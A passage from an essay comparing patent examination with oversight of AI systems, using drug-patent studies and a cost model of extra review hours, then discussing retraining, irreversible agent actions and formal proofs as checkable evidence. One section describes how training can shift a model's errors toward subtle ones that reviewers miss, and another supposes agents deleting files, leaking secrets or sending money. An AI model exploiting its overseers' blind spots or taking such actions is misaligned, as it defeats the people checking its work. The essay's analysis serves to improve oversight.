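More time for patent examination is justified if the next hour prevents enough harm to cover its cost. Some critics object that examination can't be perfect. In IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’*, the patent attorney Gene Quinn says it is irrational to expect perfection from an application that costs $10,000 to $20,000 when challengers spend $1 million attacking the patent. He is right, but an extra hour can prevent enough harm to justify its cost without making examination perfect.

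The same article discusses what counts as a bad patent. Some canceled patents were not examination errors, because the Supreme Court has changed the rules on eligible subject matter and the appeal board used to read claims differently from the courts.

IPBiz's *Putnam and Tepperman revisit rational ignorance* (2004) argues that a patent on hydrinos, a supposed form of hydrogen that most physicists reject, may be worthless but doesn't stop anyone from doing anything useful. This supports Lemley's second premise, though only for patents that nobody would want to infringe.

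Practitioners also dispute the remedy. One, commenting on a summary by Frakes and Wasserman (2018), wrote that the problem was skill, because their own team could usually find far better prior art than the examiner in about ten minutes. Skill clearly matters, but the same examiners grant more patents when they are given less time. *Fixing the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2012) concludes that the system can improve but probably won't eliminate bad patents.

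### Drug patents

Avoiding a lawsuit is only part of the value of a correct decision. To estimate the rest, Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, studied drug patents, which can keep cheaper copies off the market.

A drug usually has a primary patent on its active ingredient and later *secondary patents* on features such as a slow-release capsule. The secondary patents expire after the primary one, so they can delay generic competition even if the patent office should never have granted them.

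The study followed examiners for a year before and a year after each promotion and checked whether the European office had granted a patent on the same invention. For secondary patents, the share also granted in Europe was steady before the promotion, then fell by 9.7 percentage points and recovered after several quarters. For patents on active ingredients, the drop was 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

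We would expect that difference if time is the cause. An examiner can search for a chemical structure directly, and the law has fairly clear rules about when a similar compound is obvious. Deciding whether a slow-release version was obvious takes a broader search and more judgment. The effect was also weaker when examiners might have had the European search report to work from. Secondary patents improved after every examiner received two more hours in 2010.

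Frakes and Wasserman then estimated the effect of giving examiners 50 percent more time on all 23,418 secondary drug applications filed in a year. The extra time would cost about $20 million, or $850 per application, and save $32 million in lawsuit costs. The estimated savings range from $4 million to $47 million, so savings on lawsuits alone might not cover the cost.

The effect on drug prices is much larger. The average drug's last patent would expire 162 days sooner, but litigation would have achieved 68 percent of that anyway. The remaining 52 days, across about 119 new drugs a year, add up to 16.9 years of earlier competition. Buyers would save $3.9 billion in present value.

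Most of that $3.9 billion is money that patients and insurers would keep and drug companies would lose. The net gain to society, from people who could newly get the drug, is about $90 million. Lower profits could also mean fewer new drugs. On the study's most pessimistic estimate, the reform would prevent 1.1 new drugs, and Frakes and Wasserman calculate that each would have to be worth $3.5 billion to cancel the buyers' savings. To cancel the $90 million net gain, each would have to be worth only $82 million, which a useful medicine could easily exceed. The study makes a strong case that more examination time produces better drug patents, but whether society gains overall depends on how much research is funded by profits from the bad ones.

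### When is another hour worth buying?

An extra hour of review is worth buying if

errors prevented × average cost of an error > price of the hour

An hour of an examiner's time costs about $86, based on Frakes and Wasserman's figures. In the simple search model, 40 of 100 claims are bad and a 20-hour search misses four of them. A 21st hour on every claim would catch another 0.44 bad claims, or about one for every 230 extra hours. The extra hour is therefore worth paying for if the average false acceptance costs more than about $20,000.

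That average can depend almost entirely on a few cases, for example when 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $1,000 each and the other costs far more.

| Cost of the worst error | Average cost of an error | Value of the 21st hour | Hours of search worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2,000 | $9 | Less than 1 |
| $100 million | $101,000 | $440 | 35 |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $44,000 | 75 |

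When errors cost little, even a careful reviewer should spend very little time checking. But raising the worst cost from $100 million to $10 billion adds only 40 hours of review, because by then the search has found nearly everything it can. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, as in the earlier version of the model, the review time in the last row rises to 165 hours.

Rare harms also make the value of extra checking hard to estimate. If the $100 million error is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the 21st hour is worth $9 again, and few overseers could tell from experience which rate is right.

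Lemley's argument depends on being able to check later. Suppose a $1 million lawsuit can stop the $100 million error early enough to prevent 99 percent of the harm. The error then costs $2 million in total, and the 21st hour is worth only $13. If the harm happens all at once, the lawsuit comes too late and the hour is worth $440. Neglecting the first check can be reasonable when the second one works, but not when the damage is irreversible.

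### Rerunning, inspecting and retraining the claimant

The biggest advantage AI oversight has over patent examination is probably that developers can experiment on a model and retrain it. A developer can give a model the same task a hundred times, change one detail and compare the results. It can also examine the model's internal activity, although Wen and colleagues found this unreliable after RLHF. If it finds a fault, retraining can correct every copy at once. A patent office can do none of this to applicants. It has to reject each overbroad claim separately, and the same attorney may then file a similar one.

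Retraining can also fit the model to its overseer's weaknesses, a problem that patent examination has only in a mild form. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. They miss 50 of the 100. If training then removes the errors that reviewers caught, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain. The model now makes half as many errors, but reviewers miss 41 of the remaining 50, which raises their miss rate from 50 to 82 percent.

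The outcome is worse if training replaces the 45 obvious errors with subtle ones, because reviewers then let through about 82 errors instead of 50. Patent attorneys also learn what examiners overlook, but AI oversight is harder in this respect because attorneys learn slowly, one case at a time.

### Motives, speed and actions that can't be undone

An examiner knows that the applicant wants the broadest patent worth paying for. The applicant's concessions are easy to trust because they hurt the applicant's own case. A model's admission is weaker evidence when nobody knows what the model is aiming for, or whether it has a stable aim, and this makes AI oversight harder. Debate partly solves this problem by giving each side a position to defend.

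The number of outputs also makes checking AI harder. Each patent application costs thousands of dollars to prepare, which limits filings, whereas another AI answer costs very little. According to Theorem's *lf-lean*, people can't review all the code that AI produces. A developer can slow its model down or let work queue, as the patent office does, but it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

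Whether AI mistakes are easier to undo than patent mistakes depends on what the AI is doing. A bad patent can last for years. In Lemley's data, courts reached a final decision on a disputed patent's validity an average of 8.6 years after the patent's date. A developer can simply throw away a bad draft or a failed test program, so overseeing that kind of AI work is easier. But an agent can also publish a secret, delete the only copy of a file or send money to a thief, and no later ruling will reverse those actions. Overseeing them is harder, and the calculation above supports far more review before the agent acts.

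A developer can often tell in advance which AI outputs are dangerous, but the patent office can't tell which applications will matter. In the drug study, the office would have to pay for extra time on 23,418 applications, although only about 411 secondary patents a year end up protecting an approved drug. An AI agent usually needs permission to move money or delete files, so its developer can refuse those requests by default and reserve long reviews for them. Lemley's advice to concentrate on the few cases that matter may therefore work better for AI than for patents, because the close check can come before the harm.

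### Evidence that is cheap to check

An overseer can also make the claimant do more of the work. Lemley considered requiring applicants to search the prior art themselves, and estimated that this would add $8,000 to $10,000 to the cost of most applications. The examiner would still have to search again to check that the applicant's search missed nothing.

A formal proof is different because a computer can check it mechanically, even when the proof is very hard to find. The checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote it or why. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. People had needed months to verify the original 129-page proof.

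In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same idea to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). With a proof checker, nobody has to read them, which at one line per second would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 years of a patent examiner's examining time.

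The libraries came from a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such tests can only show that the inputs tried were safe, while a proof covers every input within its limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of the computer. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. An image library covered by these proofs could still return the wrong picture.

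People still have to read the statements being proved. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of formal statements, though this was much easier than checking every argument by hand. Theorem writes a general rule that generates the statements for many tasks, so that people review the rule only once.

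The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes tests of a verified compression program that uncovered a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needs to run but the proof did not cover.

Even with these limits, evidence that takes little effort to obtain makes overseeing AI easier than examining patents wherever someone can specify exactly what a correct output must do. It also removes much of the advantage of a claimant who knows more than the overseer, because the checker accepts only arguments it can verify.

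Nobody can do this for obviousness. To prove that the self-lighting umbrella was not obvious, the inventor would have to rule out every combination of earlier knowledge, and no complete list of that knowledge exists. Lemley notes that much of the most relevant prior art consists of sales and uses that are not in any searchable database. Even a complete list would not be enough, because the legal test is whether a person of ordinary skill would have found the step obvious, and no formal rule defines what such a person would think.

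Many AI outputs, such as research plans, have no such proof either, but parts of them may be checkable. A model can attach the source passage for each quotation and a script that reproduces each calculation. The reviewer can then spend the time this saves on the judgments that no program can check.
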